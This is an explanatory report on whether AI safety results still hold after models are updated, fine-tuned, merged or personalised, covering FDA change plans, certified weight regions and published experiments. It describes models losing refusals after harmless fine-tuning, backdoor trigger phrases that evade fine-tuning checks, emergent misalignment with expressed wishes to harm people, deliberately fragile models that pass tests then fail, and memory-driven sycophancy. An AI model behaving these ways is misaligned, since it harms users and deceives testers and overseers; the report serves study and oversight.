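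This spread may happen quickly. AISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that, for some skills, open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the largest developers would still need their own rules, because some risks will appear first, or in their most serious form, in the most advanced systems. That is a good argument for supervising those companies, but it gives little help to a hospital that runs its own fine-tuned copy of an open model and needs to know whether its changes have invalidated the original developer's tests.

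## A claim about a permitted range of changes

A developer could answer the hospital's question in advance by specifying in the safety claim what may change, how to test each new version and what result it must reach. The claim would then cover any version that met those terms, including future versions. Some medical device makers in the United States already work this way.

### Change plans for medical devices

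The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before manufacturers may sell them, and a significant change to a device usually requires a new marketing submission. This is awkward for manufacturers of AI devices, who want to retrain their models as they collect more data. In 2019 the FDA proposed the *predetermined change control plan*, which it reviews together with the device. Congress later gave these plans a legal basis. A manufacturer needs no new submission for a change that its plan covers, provided it makes the change in the way the plan describes. Plans are optional, as FDA staff explained in *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers.

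The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, divides a plan into three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and how well the changed device should perform. The FDA recommends listing only a few changes, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer also says how often it expects to make them, and whether every device will get the same update or each hospital its own.
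- The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the pass marks in advance.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, against the unmodified device.

Comparing new versions with the original device prevents small losses from adding up. If each version is allowed to detect up to 2 percentage points fewer emergencies than the one before, five updates could lower the detection rate by 10 points with every update staying within the limit. If the manufacturer instead applies that limit by comparing every version with the original, the total loss can't exceed 2 points.

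The FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself, even continuously. It suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for such updates, much as Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest for assistants that learn in use. But under any plan, the device must stay within its intended use. A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

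### One monitor, two updates

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a patient monitor for intensive care. Its software reads signals such as blood pressure and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's.

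In one scenario, the manufacturer retrains and tests the model as the protocol requires. False alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin. The manufacturer updates the label, informs users, records the change and releases the new version without a new submission.

In another scenario, retraining leaves both measures unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, which requires a new submission. The FDA never reviewed the monitor for prediction, and the plan did not mention prediction or include a method for testing it.

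A manufacturer can also depart from its protocol when making a planned change. In a third example, a company has software that recommends ventilator settings and retrains it for a group of patients named in its plan. But it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it too needs a new submission.

### A real update

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan. Under its change plan, IMVARIA added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, version 2 falls back on version 1.

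*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, and version 1 identified 34. Of the 217 patients without it, version 2 correctly cleared 191 and version 1 cleared 188. The versions disagreed about 10 patients, and version 2 was right about 8 of them.

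The plan required version 2 to meet the original device's performance targets and to be less than 10 percentage points worse than version 1. Version 2's sensitivity was 3.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 points lower to 9.1 points higher. The company could therefore rule out a 10-point loss but could not show that version 2 was better. By the same calculation, a version that found three fewer patients than version 1 would also have passed this comparison, so the separate performance targets matter.

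Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, and they acknowledge that reusing the original patients is not independent validation. It does make the comparison more precise, because both versions are tested on the same scans. But a company that tests many versions on the same 300 people will eventually favour one that happens to perform well on them. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will prevent this.

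Most AI devices are still authorised without such a plan. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one, and 15 of those 28 were in radiology. The FDA published its final guidance only in December of that year, so the share may have risen since. Other countries may also adopt such plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for doing so.

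### Keeping a safety case up to date

A change plan works for changes that a manufacturer can list. A safety case, the structured argument that McDermid and colleagues recommend, can be more flexible. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) ties a safety case to a given operational context, so somebody has to check whether the argument still holds if the system or the context changes.

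Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for advanced AI mostly justify a single decision to release a model. In older industries, engineers maintain the case from the start of development until they retire the system. They consider an aircraft engine safe because of how they designed it, and tests such as bird strikes are only one part of the argument. A developer that can explain *why* a model is safe can also work out which changes in an update would undermine that explanation, whereas one that argues only that it tested the model and found nothing dangerous has to start again with the next model.

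In 2024 Cârlan and co-authors proposed keeping safety cases current by linking each argument to evidence that the developer rechecks when the system changes. For example, a developer might argue that its app won't help anyone make a pathogen because a filter blocks 99% of such requests and the model knows too little to help with the rest. When the developer updates the filter, the link shows that the blocking rate needs to be measured again, but the developer can keep its evidence about the model's knowledge. If the new filter blocks only 90%, the developer knows which part of the argument has failed.

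Rechecking the evidence automatically should take much less work than rewriting the whole case, but it does not test the reasoning. For example, an automatic check would have confirmed that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos shared the same weights, but would have missed the effect of Fable's fallback models on its behaviour. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already believed. Automatic checks could make that worse if people stopped reading the argument.

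### A region of safe weights

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mathematical version of a permitted range. Before any update, the method calculates a region of weight values within which the model is certain to keep a stated property. It then confines every update to that region.

Suppose the formula that prices a flat at 4,000 euros per square metre must keep its estimate for a 100-square-metre flat within 10,000 euros of the current 400,000. Any weight from 3,900 to 4,100 meets this requirement. If retraining produces a weight of 4,250, the method replaces it with the nearest permitted value, 4,100. The requirement then holds without another test, whatever data or training method produced the 4,250.

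For a larger model, let *θ* stand for all the weights. Let *φ*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) measure how badly the model does on an input *x* whose correct answer is *y*, and let *δ* be the worst acceptable average. A connected region *T* that contains the current weights is safe if

E[*φ*(*θ′*, *x*, *y*)] ≤ *δ* for every *θ′* in *T*,

where E is the average over the inputs the model is meant to handle. A region containing only the current weights would qualify, but it would allow no updates, so the researchers look for the largest region they can find.

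Searching every possible shape would take too long, so their experiments use boxes, in which each weight has its own lower and upper limit. They check a box with *interval bound propagation*, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. This gives a limit on how wrong the model could be on each example for any weights in the box. It takes at most four times as much computation as running the model normally. An optimisation program enlarges the box while keeping this worst case acceptable. If the model learns several tasks in turn, its weights have to stay inside the box for each earlier task.

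The researchers can check only a sample of inputs, so they add a safety margin. For a score between 0 and 1, the margin is √(ln 20 / (2*N*)), where *N* is the number of examples and the permitted chance of error is 5%. With 1,000 examples, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so to certify an error rate of at most 10%, they need the worst case they calculate on the sample to be 6.1% or less.

### Small models and frozen layers

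The experiments involved fairly small sets of weights.

| Task | Model | What later updates could change |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | A network with two small convolutional layers and one dense layer | The whole network |
| Recognising objects in photographs | ResNet18, which has about 11 million weights | The final layer, a few thousand weights |
| Detecting hate speech, and judging sentiment in several languages | Language models that turn text into lists of numbers | A one-layer classifier added on top |

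In each case, the certified property was accuracy on the task the model had learned earlier. On the image tasks, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' method generally matched established methods for preventing a model from forgetting, and could also guarantee a minimum accuracy. The guarantees were cautious, and in one photograph test the guaranteed minimum was lower than the accuracy other methods achieved without a guarantee. Confining the hate speech classifier's updates sometimes slightly reduced its accuracy on the new data, but its guarantee on the old data remained useful.

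Knowing the next task in advance helped a great deal. In one experiment with digits, an ordinary box left so little useful room for change that the model reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. When the researchers used sample data from that task to decide which weights to leave free, average accuracy rose to 73%, although it varied widely between runs. The FDA's plans also require a manufacturer to know in advance roughly what it will want to change.

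The method is harder to apply to large models. The calculated ranges get wider as they pass through more layers, so the early layers of a deep network may have to stay almost fixed. The paper presents its results as evidence that formal guarantees can work for products built on language models. That claim is fair for a classifier attached to a frozen language model, but none of the experiments certified a chatbot's refusals after its own weights had changed.

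A published box would still be more informative than a hash. Anyone with a modified file could compare each weight with its limits to see whether the guarantee still applied. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could also keep every update inside the box. It could not control changes made by someone who had downloaded the weights, but the check would show whether that person's version had left the box.

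### Properties that nobody wrote down

Even a perfect certificate guarantees only the stated property. If a hate-speech classifier must be right about 90% of posts overall, an update could make it wrong about every post in a dialect that accounts for 5% of them, and the guarantee would still hold. The certificate doesn't limit new abilities either. A guarantee that the FDA's patient monitor would keep detecting emergencies would not have prevented the monitor from learning to predict them.

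That new ability was welcome, and the manufacturer noticed it. But a general model might get better at virology during training meant to improve its coding, and its developer might not think to check. A plan for such a model would need upper limits on dangerous abilities as well as minimum standards for good behaviour, and testers would have to look hard for the dangerous abilities after each update.

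A chatbot's plan would also have to cover many more properties. The monitor's plan sets requirements for two, false alarms and sensitivity, but a chatbot gives medical advice, writes software and comforts the lonely, among thousands of other uses. If its plan had 1,000 tests, each with a 5% chance of failing a harmless update by bad luck, a harmless update would fail about 50. The developer could make the tests easier to pass, but would then miss more real damage. The FDA's rule about intended use would not help much, because a chatbot's users decide what to use it for.

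Regulators are still working on this problem. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, and asked for views on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports assessing a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. This is a sensible way to decide how much evidence to demand, but a manufacturer would still have to work out which of a general model's many behaviours to test.

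Change plans look more promising for narrow products built on general models. A hospital tool that summarises patients' notes has a fairly short list of requirements, such as including every allergy and never confusing two patients. Its maker could plan to revise the prompt or fine-tune the model again, and release the result only if the tool still met those requirements. Planning to replace the underlying model would be much harder, because the maker may not know what the next one can do or when the developer will withdraw the old one.

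## Does a safety result survive fine-tuning and merging?

The maker of such a tool would have much less to retest if the original developer's safety results still held after fine-tuning. Experiments since 2023 show that results about refusals often don't hold, even when the fine-tuning data is harmless. How much refusals weaken depends on the model, the data and the training settings, and is hard to predict without rerunning the tests.

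### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service and Llama-2-7b-Chat with Meta's official recipe. They then tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that the companies' policies prohibited, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

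The harmless training data came from public collections. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. Each model was trained on the data for one pass.

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
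| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

In the first row, the number of fully compliant answers rose from about 18 to about 105 out of 330. The starting rates differ because each collection has its own system prompt, but Qi and colleagues used the same prompt before and after training, so the prompt can't explain the rise. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more consistently than the others, and an average over all 11 categories wouldn't show this difference.

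Deliberate attacks did far more damage. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten explicitly harmful examples, for less than $0.20, raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. This is why worst-case research such as the gpt-oss study assumes that an attacker can remove a model's refusals. The results for harmless data are more relevant to a hospital, because it isn't trying to attack the model.

Qi and colleagues also added examples of refusals to the harmless data. After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 31.8% without these examples, 19.7% with 500 of them, and 22.1% with 1,000. The two lower rates are still about four times the original 5.5%.

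### What the training changes

*Lost in Refusal* (2026) tests whether fine-tuning weakens refusals simply by damaging the model overall, using models fine-tuned on harmless data in several languages. General damage was plausible because the fine-tuned model's score on its own task had fallen from 6.32 to 5.89. To test this, the researchers made two random changes to the original weights, each as large in every part of the network as the change from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the rate of unsafe answers by 14.1 percentage points, while neither random change raised it detectably.

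When the researchers applied only a quarter of the fine-tuning change, unsafe answers to Korean prompts rose by 4.0 points, with no detectable fall in the task score. They also trained a model on one-sentence news summaries. It got better at summarising, but its rate of unsafe answers in Korean rose by 4.5 points. These analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that a customer can't judge safety by how far the weights moved or by how well the new model performs its task.

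*DataShield* (2026) offers a likely reason. After harmless fine-tuning, models could still recognise harmful requests but had become more willing to comply with requests in general. This is plausible because nearly every example in a dataset like Alpaca shows a model complying with a request.

Safety scores can also vary by chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examines 150 fine-tuned snapshots of two models. Scores differed between snapshots that had the same training data and settings but different random seeds (numbers that determine chance events in training, such as the order of the examples). They also changed with temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. A hospital that repeats last month's fine-tuning on the same data therefore can't assume that last month's safety result applies to the new snapshot.

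### Medical models

Several medical models did worse on safety tests than the general models they started from, even though their makers had good reason to want careful behaviour. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests medical safety in Japanese conversations of several turns. Qwen3-8B, a general model, scored 5.60, while II-Medical-8B, a medical version of it, scored 4.50. The gap was wider between Qwen3-32B, which scored 6.40, and its medical version, which scored 4.85. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that another medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on all six of its measures, including how it handled contradictions, emotional pressure and patients' demographic details.

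Medical fine-tuning can preserve or even improve a model's safety, but apparently only when the developer works on safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that one medical fine-tune, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

The hospital may not know what its supplier did. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organisations can download fine-tuned models from public collections and reuse them without repeating the original safety training, often without fully knowing how the supplier trained them. If the hospital uses such a model, the original developer's system card describes a model that the hospital has never run.

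### Checks by fine-tuning services

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can check each fine-tuned model before anyone uses it. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests every fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and advice on committing crimes. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. Microsoft first screens the training data, and the job fails if any harmful content exceeds a set severity. Microsoft then tests the trained model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it.

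The test of the finished model is the more important of these checks, because it can catch a loss of refusals whatever caused it. No screen for harmful content would reject Alpaca, because it contains nothing harmful. In 2023, OpenAI's screening did not stop even the explicitly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues submitted, although GPT-4 gave all 100 of them the highest harmfulness score when the researchers had it rate them.

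Such a test still leaves gaps. OpenAI doesn't state its pass marks on that page, and it advises customers to run their own evaluations too. The test can also change. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a dataset that had passed earlier now failed with the same seed and settings. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to fix the problem. This is only one customer's experience, but it is a good reason to date any claim that a model "passed OpenAI's checks".

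A customer can also try to deceive the check. Qi and colleagues made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that fully complied with 4.2% of harmful requests when they were worded normally, and with 63.3% when the same requests included a secret phrase. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes a more thorough inspection, in which an AI agent examines the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one, then rates the risk from 0 to 10. The agent's tasks include checking whether bad behaviour in one subject has spread to others.

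### Narrow training, broad change

That question comes from a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, expressing a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. A control model trained on secure code did not behave this way, so the flaws were responsible, rather than training on code in general.

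A model that has lost some refusals does what a malicious user asks, whereas an emergently misaligned model may give a malicious answer to an innocent question.

The rate depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards because their results were interesting. On 48 questions that they had registered in advance, the rate was 6%.

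Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They had each model complete 240 unfinished sentences three times each, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10. One sentence was about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. After training on secure code, the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun and killing them.

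The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both of two training runs, while three others showed it in one of the two. The two consistent models each have more than 200 billion weights, and larger models generally changed more, with a correlation of 0.67. Today's best models are probably large too, so this is not very reassuring about them. But the correlation comes mainly from the few models with more than 200 billion weights, so it is weak evidence about how the effect grows with size.

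Schreiber and Goldstein count a model as emergently misaligned only if it does significantly worse after fine-tuning on insecure code than after fine-tuning on secure code. This is the right way to measure the effect of the code's flaws. But secure code also made some models slightly worse, and a customer wants to know the total change from the model the developer tested. The finding that most of the open models did not become emergently misaligned therefore doesn't mean their original safety results still hold.

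Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven, so a fine-tuned model can do well on one question and badly on the next. They also found that a model's internal activity on each test question before fine-tuning helped predict how well it would do on that question afterwards. If this works for other models, testers could concentrate on the questions a fine-tuned model is most likely to fail.

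### Stopping early, and hiding the problem

In most of the code experiments, the models learned the task before they became misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and was still no more misaligned than its secure-code version. In five of the seven training runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long.

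Their own medical experiment limits that conclusion. They trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned, on average after 39% of the training. Stopping early never prevented this while keeping 90% of the task performance. The training data was close in subject to the test questions about harm and safety, which may be why learning the task was so hard to separate from becoming misaligned. Misalignment and untruthfulness also often occurred separately. Only five of the 15 affected cases showed both, so a tester who measured only one could easily have missed the other.

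Some remedies may also hide misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein tried hostile prompts on models whose training they had stopped early. DeepSeek-V3.1 resisted them about as well as its secure-code version, but Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three remedies that developers use. All three lowered the rate of misaligned answers, but misalignment remained in some contexts, including harmless ones. A low rate after a remedy is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond to prompts that the testers didn't try.

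Screening the training data may also fail to catch this sort of change. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make that model misaligned, though a person reading them would have seen nothing wrong.

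### Same answers, different updates

All of these studies begin with a model that passed its safety tests and then show that it changed. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test of a model's answers can establish beforehand whether it will change, however many questions the tester asks.

To see why, suppose a model has only two weights, *a* and *b*, and outputs *abx* for an input *x*. One copy has *a* = 0 and *b* = 0, and another has *a* = 0 and *b* = 10. Both output 0 for every input, so a tester who sees only outputs can't tell them apart.

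Now a customer trains each copy for one step on a single example, in which the input is 1 and the right output is 1. The loss, which measures how wrong the model is, is half the squared error, ½(*abx* − *y*)². Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, multiplied by a learning rate of 0.1:

new *a* = *a* − 0.1 × (*abx* − *y*) × *bx*

new *b* = *b* − 0.1 × (*abx* − *y*) × *ax*

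Both copies start with an error of −1. In the first copy, *a* and *b* are both 0, so neither weight changes and the output stays at 0. In the second copy, the new *a* is 0 − 0.1 × (−1) × 10 = 1, and *b* stays at 10. The output for an input of 1 is now 1 × 10 × 1 = 10. The two copies gave identical answers before training and were trained identically, but they now behave differently. The large value of *b* had no effect on the output while *a* was 0, but it made *a* very sensitive to training.

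Bakman and colleagues extend this to large networks. The last two layers of a network multiply their input by two tables of numbers, *W*₁ and then *W*₂. Multiplying *W*₁ by another table *A*, and *W*₂ by the inverse of *A*, leaves every output unchanged because the two changes cancel out, like multiplying by 5 and then dividing by 5. But it changes how the layers respond to training. They prove that, under mild conditions, somebody can choose *A* so that one training step on harmless data makes the network give any forbidden answer that person wants.

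The proof applies only to tests that look at a model's answers. Someone inspecting the weights might notice the difference. The certified updates of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues avoid this problem because they limit the weights themselves. Retesting the model after the update also works.

### Three tests of hidden fragility

The proof shows that such networks exist, but not that anyone can build a useful language model with this flaw, so Bakman and colleagues built some. They trained copies of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to behave well at first but badly after one more training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca. For comparison, they applied the same step to the ordinary models.

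They tested safety with AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions. They tested honesty with trivia questions that an honest model would try to answer correctly, and privacy with questions about invented authors whose details the models should no longer reveal.

| Model | Safe answers to harmful requests | Correct trivia answers | Score for revealing private details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 97.5% → 97.3% | 58.8% → 58.2% | 0% → 0% |
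| Fragile Llama | 95.4% → 8.5% | 54.9% → 6.2% | 0% → 100% |
| Ordinary Mistral | 85.2% → 80.9% | 63.5% → 67.2% | 12.5% → 15.0% |
| Fragile Mistral | 94.8% → 4.4% | 61.4% → 12.6% | 0% → 100% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral model scored as safer than the ordinary one on harmful requests, so a buyer comparing those scores would have chosen the model that failed after a single update.

Alpaca examples other than the original 32 also caused the failures, and examples from Dolly did too in most cases. Bakman and colleagues report in a summary of the work that the failures persisted over hundreds of further training steps. But school mathematics problems mostly did not cause them. After one training step on those problems, the fragile Llama model still answered 92.3% of the harmful requests safely, so a tester who tried only a mathematics update would have cleared the model. It is better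 to test with the kind of data that customers will use.

The researchers also tried to design models that would fail after a much smaller training step, but these models either did badly on the safety tests from the start or did not fail afterwards.

Bakman and colleagues also report that a model can hide more as its scale increases. In theory, a network whose hidden layer has *h* units can conceal up to *h* − 1 forbidden answers and reveal them all after one update step. To test this, they had a model conceal random sequences of tokens. A sequence counted as hidden if the model gave it a probability of at most 10% before the update and at least 90% after it. The number of sequences the model could hide rose roughly in line with the number of trainable weights. But they varied only the size of an adapter on one model, Llama-3.2-3B, so the experiment supports the theory but doesn't show that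 a frontier model would hide more than a small one.

The experiments also fall short of the proof, because the networks in the proof give exactly the same answers as the safe ones, while the fragile language models only had similar scores. A larger set of questions might have revealed a difference. Bakman and colleagues reply that someone building a fragile model could include any known test in its training. That would defeat a public benchmark, but probably not a secret test.

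Bakman and colleagues made their models fragile on purpose, so their results show that a model can pass its safety tests and fail after one harmless update, but not how often this happens. They do not claim that ordinary training produces such models, and their ordinary models barely changed. However, those models were tested after only one small update, whereas the models that Qi and colleagues tested had been fine-tuned on whole datasets. People who download weights from a source they don't know and then fine-tune them have the most reason to worry about deliberate fragility.

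### Merging two safe models

To merge two versions of the same base model, engineers usually work out how each version differs from the base, multiply the differences by chosen amounts, and add the results to the base. If *w*₀ is a weight in the base model, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the same weight in the two versions, the merged weight is

*w* = *w*₀ + *λ*₁(*w*₁ − *w*₀) + *λ*₂(*w*₂ − *w*₀),

where *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how much of each difference to include. In the earlier example, a weight was 0.2 in the Japanese version and 0.4 in the mathematics version. If it is 0.25 in the base, the differences are −0.05 and 0.15, and adding half of each gives the same 0.3 as averaging.

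Averaging two safe models can produce an unsafe one. For example, a model with two weights might behave unsafely whenever their product is more than 0.2. Models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both safe, because each product is 0. Averaging them gives weights (0.5, 0.5), whose product is 0.25, so the merged model is unsafe.

Whether the merged model is safe also depends on the proportions. If a share *λ* of it comes from B, its weights are (1 − *λ*, *λ*) and their product is *λ*(1 − *λ*), which is more than 0.2 when *λ* is between about 28% and 72%. An engineer who tested a merge with 10% of B would find it safe, since the product is only 0.09, and could wrongly conclude that the two models are safe to combine in any proportion.

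Researchers have found both good and bad merges of real models. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud and colleagues, 2024) raised an early concern that one unsafe model can make the merged model unsafe. More recent results suggest that ordinary merges of safe models often stay safe. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tests merges of all ten pairs from a pool of five task-specific models. The merged models complied with almost none of AdvBench's harmful requests when no jailbreak was used. This is encouraging but covers only plain requests and a small pool of models. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that an attacker can build models that refuse harmful requests on their own but comply once merged. Like the result on fragile models, this shows that such failures are possible, but doesn't measure how often they happen by accident.

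Engineers also merge a fine-tuned model with its base model, for example to make its expressed confidence more accurate. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tests such merges for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. As the share of the base model increased, scores on a test of toxic language got worse and settled near the base model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen. The merges therefore changed how the models tended to behave, but had little effect on this measure of what they could do.

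The paper also claims that any such merge is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". The measurements are consistent with that for these two models, but the claim isn't true in general. In the example with two weights, the merged model was less safe than either model that went into it.

### Merging to restore safety

An engineer can use the same arithmetic to repair a fine-tuned model that has lost some of its refusals, by merging it with a safer version. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes SafeMERGE, a method that merges only selected layers so that the others keep what the model learned from fine-tuning. According to the survey, cautious merging may not restore enough safety, while aggressive merging often makes a model less fluent and worse at its task. The survey describes keeping both expertise and safeguards in medical merges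 as an unsolved problem.

An adapter can add safety in a similar way. *SafeGene* (2026) presents a reusable one and tests it on models from five families. On average, attacks succeeded 32.21% of the time before fine-tuning, 39.91% after it, and 28.44% once the adapter was added. By this measure, the repaired models were slightly safer than the originals. Accuracy on the new tasks barely changed, at 90.06% without the adapter and 90.12% with it. But more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded, and the improvement is an average, so a particular hospital would still need to test its own model.

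### Whose claim a merged model inherits

When two fine-tuned versions of a base model are merged, safety results may exist for the base and for each version. Strictly, none of these results applies to the merged model, because each is about a particular set of weights and the merged weights are new. The developers' claims remain true of their own models, but none of the developers has made a claim about the merged one.

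The older results can still help. If both versions resisted the same jailbreak for the same reason, the merged model probably does too, and if either had a known weakness, testers know where to look first. Testers can use the older results this way only if whoever merged the models recorded which ones they used and in what proportions. Gong, Bi and colleagues add in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) that finding the same fault in several descendants doesn't prove that they inherited it, because something else may have caused it in all of them. To find out, investigators need a record of each model's origins and separate tests of the descendants.

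Suppose a hospital merges a model that summarises patients' notes with one that writes good Danish. The hospital should repeat both developers' tests on the merged model and also test combinations that neither developer made claims about or had any reason to try, such as whether a summary in Danish still includes every allergy.

Therefore, only the person who merged the model, or someone who tests it afterwards, can make a claim about it. That may be a hobbyist with one computer. Merging also uses so little computing that a rule based on training compute would not cover it. The hobbyist can easily send the 300 or so harmful requests needed to support a claim that the model complies with fewer than 1% of such requests. A claim that the model can't help anyone build a weapon needs expert testers, and few people who merge models could pay for them.

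## What do personalisation and learning from users change?

Fine-tuning or merging produces a new model on a known date, so somebody can test it before anyone uses it. Products that learn from their users are harder to test. In some, each user's variant changes separately, as when ChatGPT remembers facts about one person. In others, the developer updates a single shared model using everybody's feedback.

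### Memory and mistaken beliefs

A model is *sycophantic* if it flatters users or agrees with them when it shouldn't. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memory makes models more sycophantic. For each of 598 questions about science, medicine and morals, a language model invented a misconception that could lead a user to the wrong answer, and two models acted out a conversation in which the user expressed it. The researchers then asked the model they were testing the original question, giving it either no history, the full conversation, or only the notes that a commercial memory system had taken from it. They counted how often a model that was right without any history switched to the user's wrong answer.

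With the full conversation, GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 5.7% of the moral questions. With notes from the memory systems Zep, MemOS and Mem0, it switched on 18.1%, 34.3% and 41.2%. The effect was much smaller for science and medicine, where the rate rose from 1.1% with the full conversation to between 2.6% and 3.7% with notes. Memory made all five tested models more sycophantic, and Kimi K2.5 reached 69.8% on the moral questions with Mem0.

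A few notes had more influence than the whole conversation they came from. Bensal and colleagues think this is because the notes often kept the user's mistaken belief but left out the assistant's correction. Mem0 supplied only 1.3 notes per moral conversation on average. Its sycophancy rate was about the same whether the assistant had criticised the user's belief (42.1%) or supported it (43.7%), but fell to 6.9% if the user had admitted the mistake. Letting the memory system read the assistant's side of the conversation, or having it write a summary, also reduced sycophancy. Memory helped when the user's belief was correct. On the moral questions, models that had been wrong switched to the right answer 72% to 87% of the time. Memory therefore seems to make a model follow the user, whether or not the user is right.

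The conversations were artificial, and each contained a misconception relevant to the later question. The rates show what can happen when users return to a subject they are wrong about, but not how often memory misleads people in practice.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges took their everyday questions to a chatbot the researchers had set up, asking an average of 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other readers judged that the poster had behaved badly. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered without any context, with a student's conversations, and with a short profile that a model had written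 from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversations (percentage points) | Change with profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

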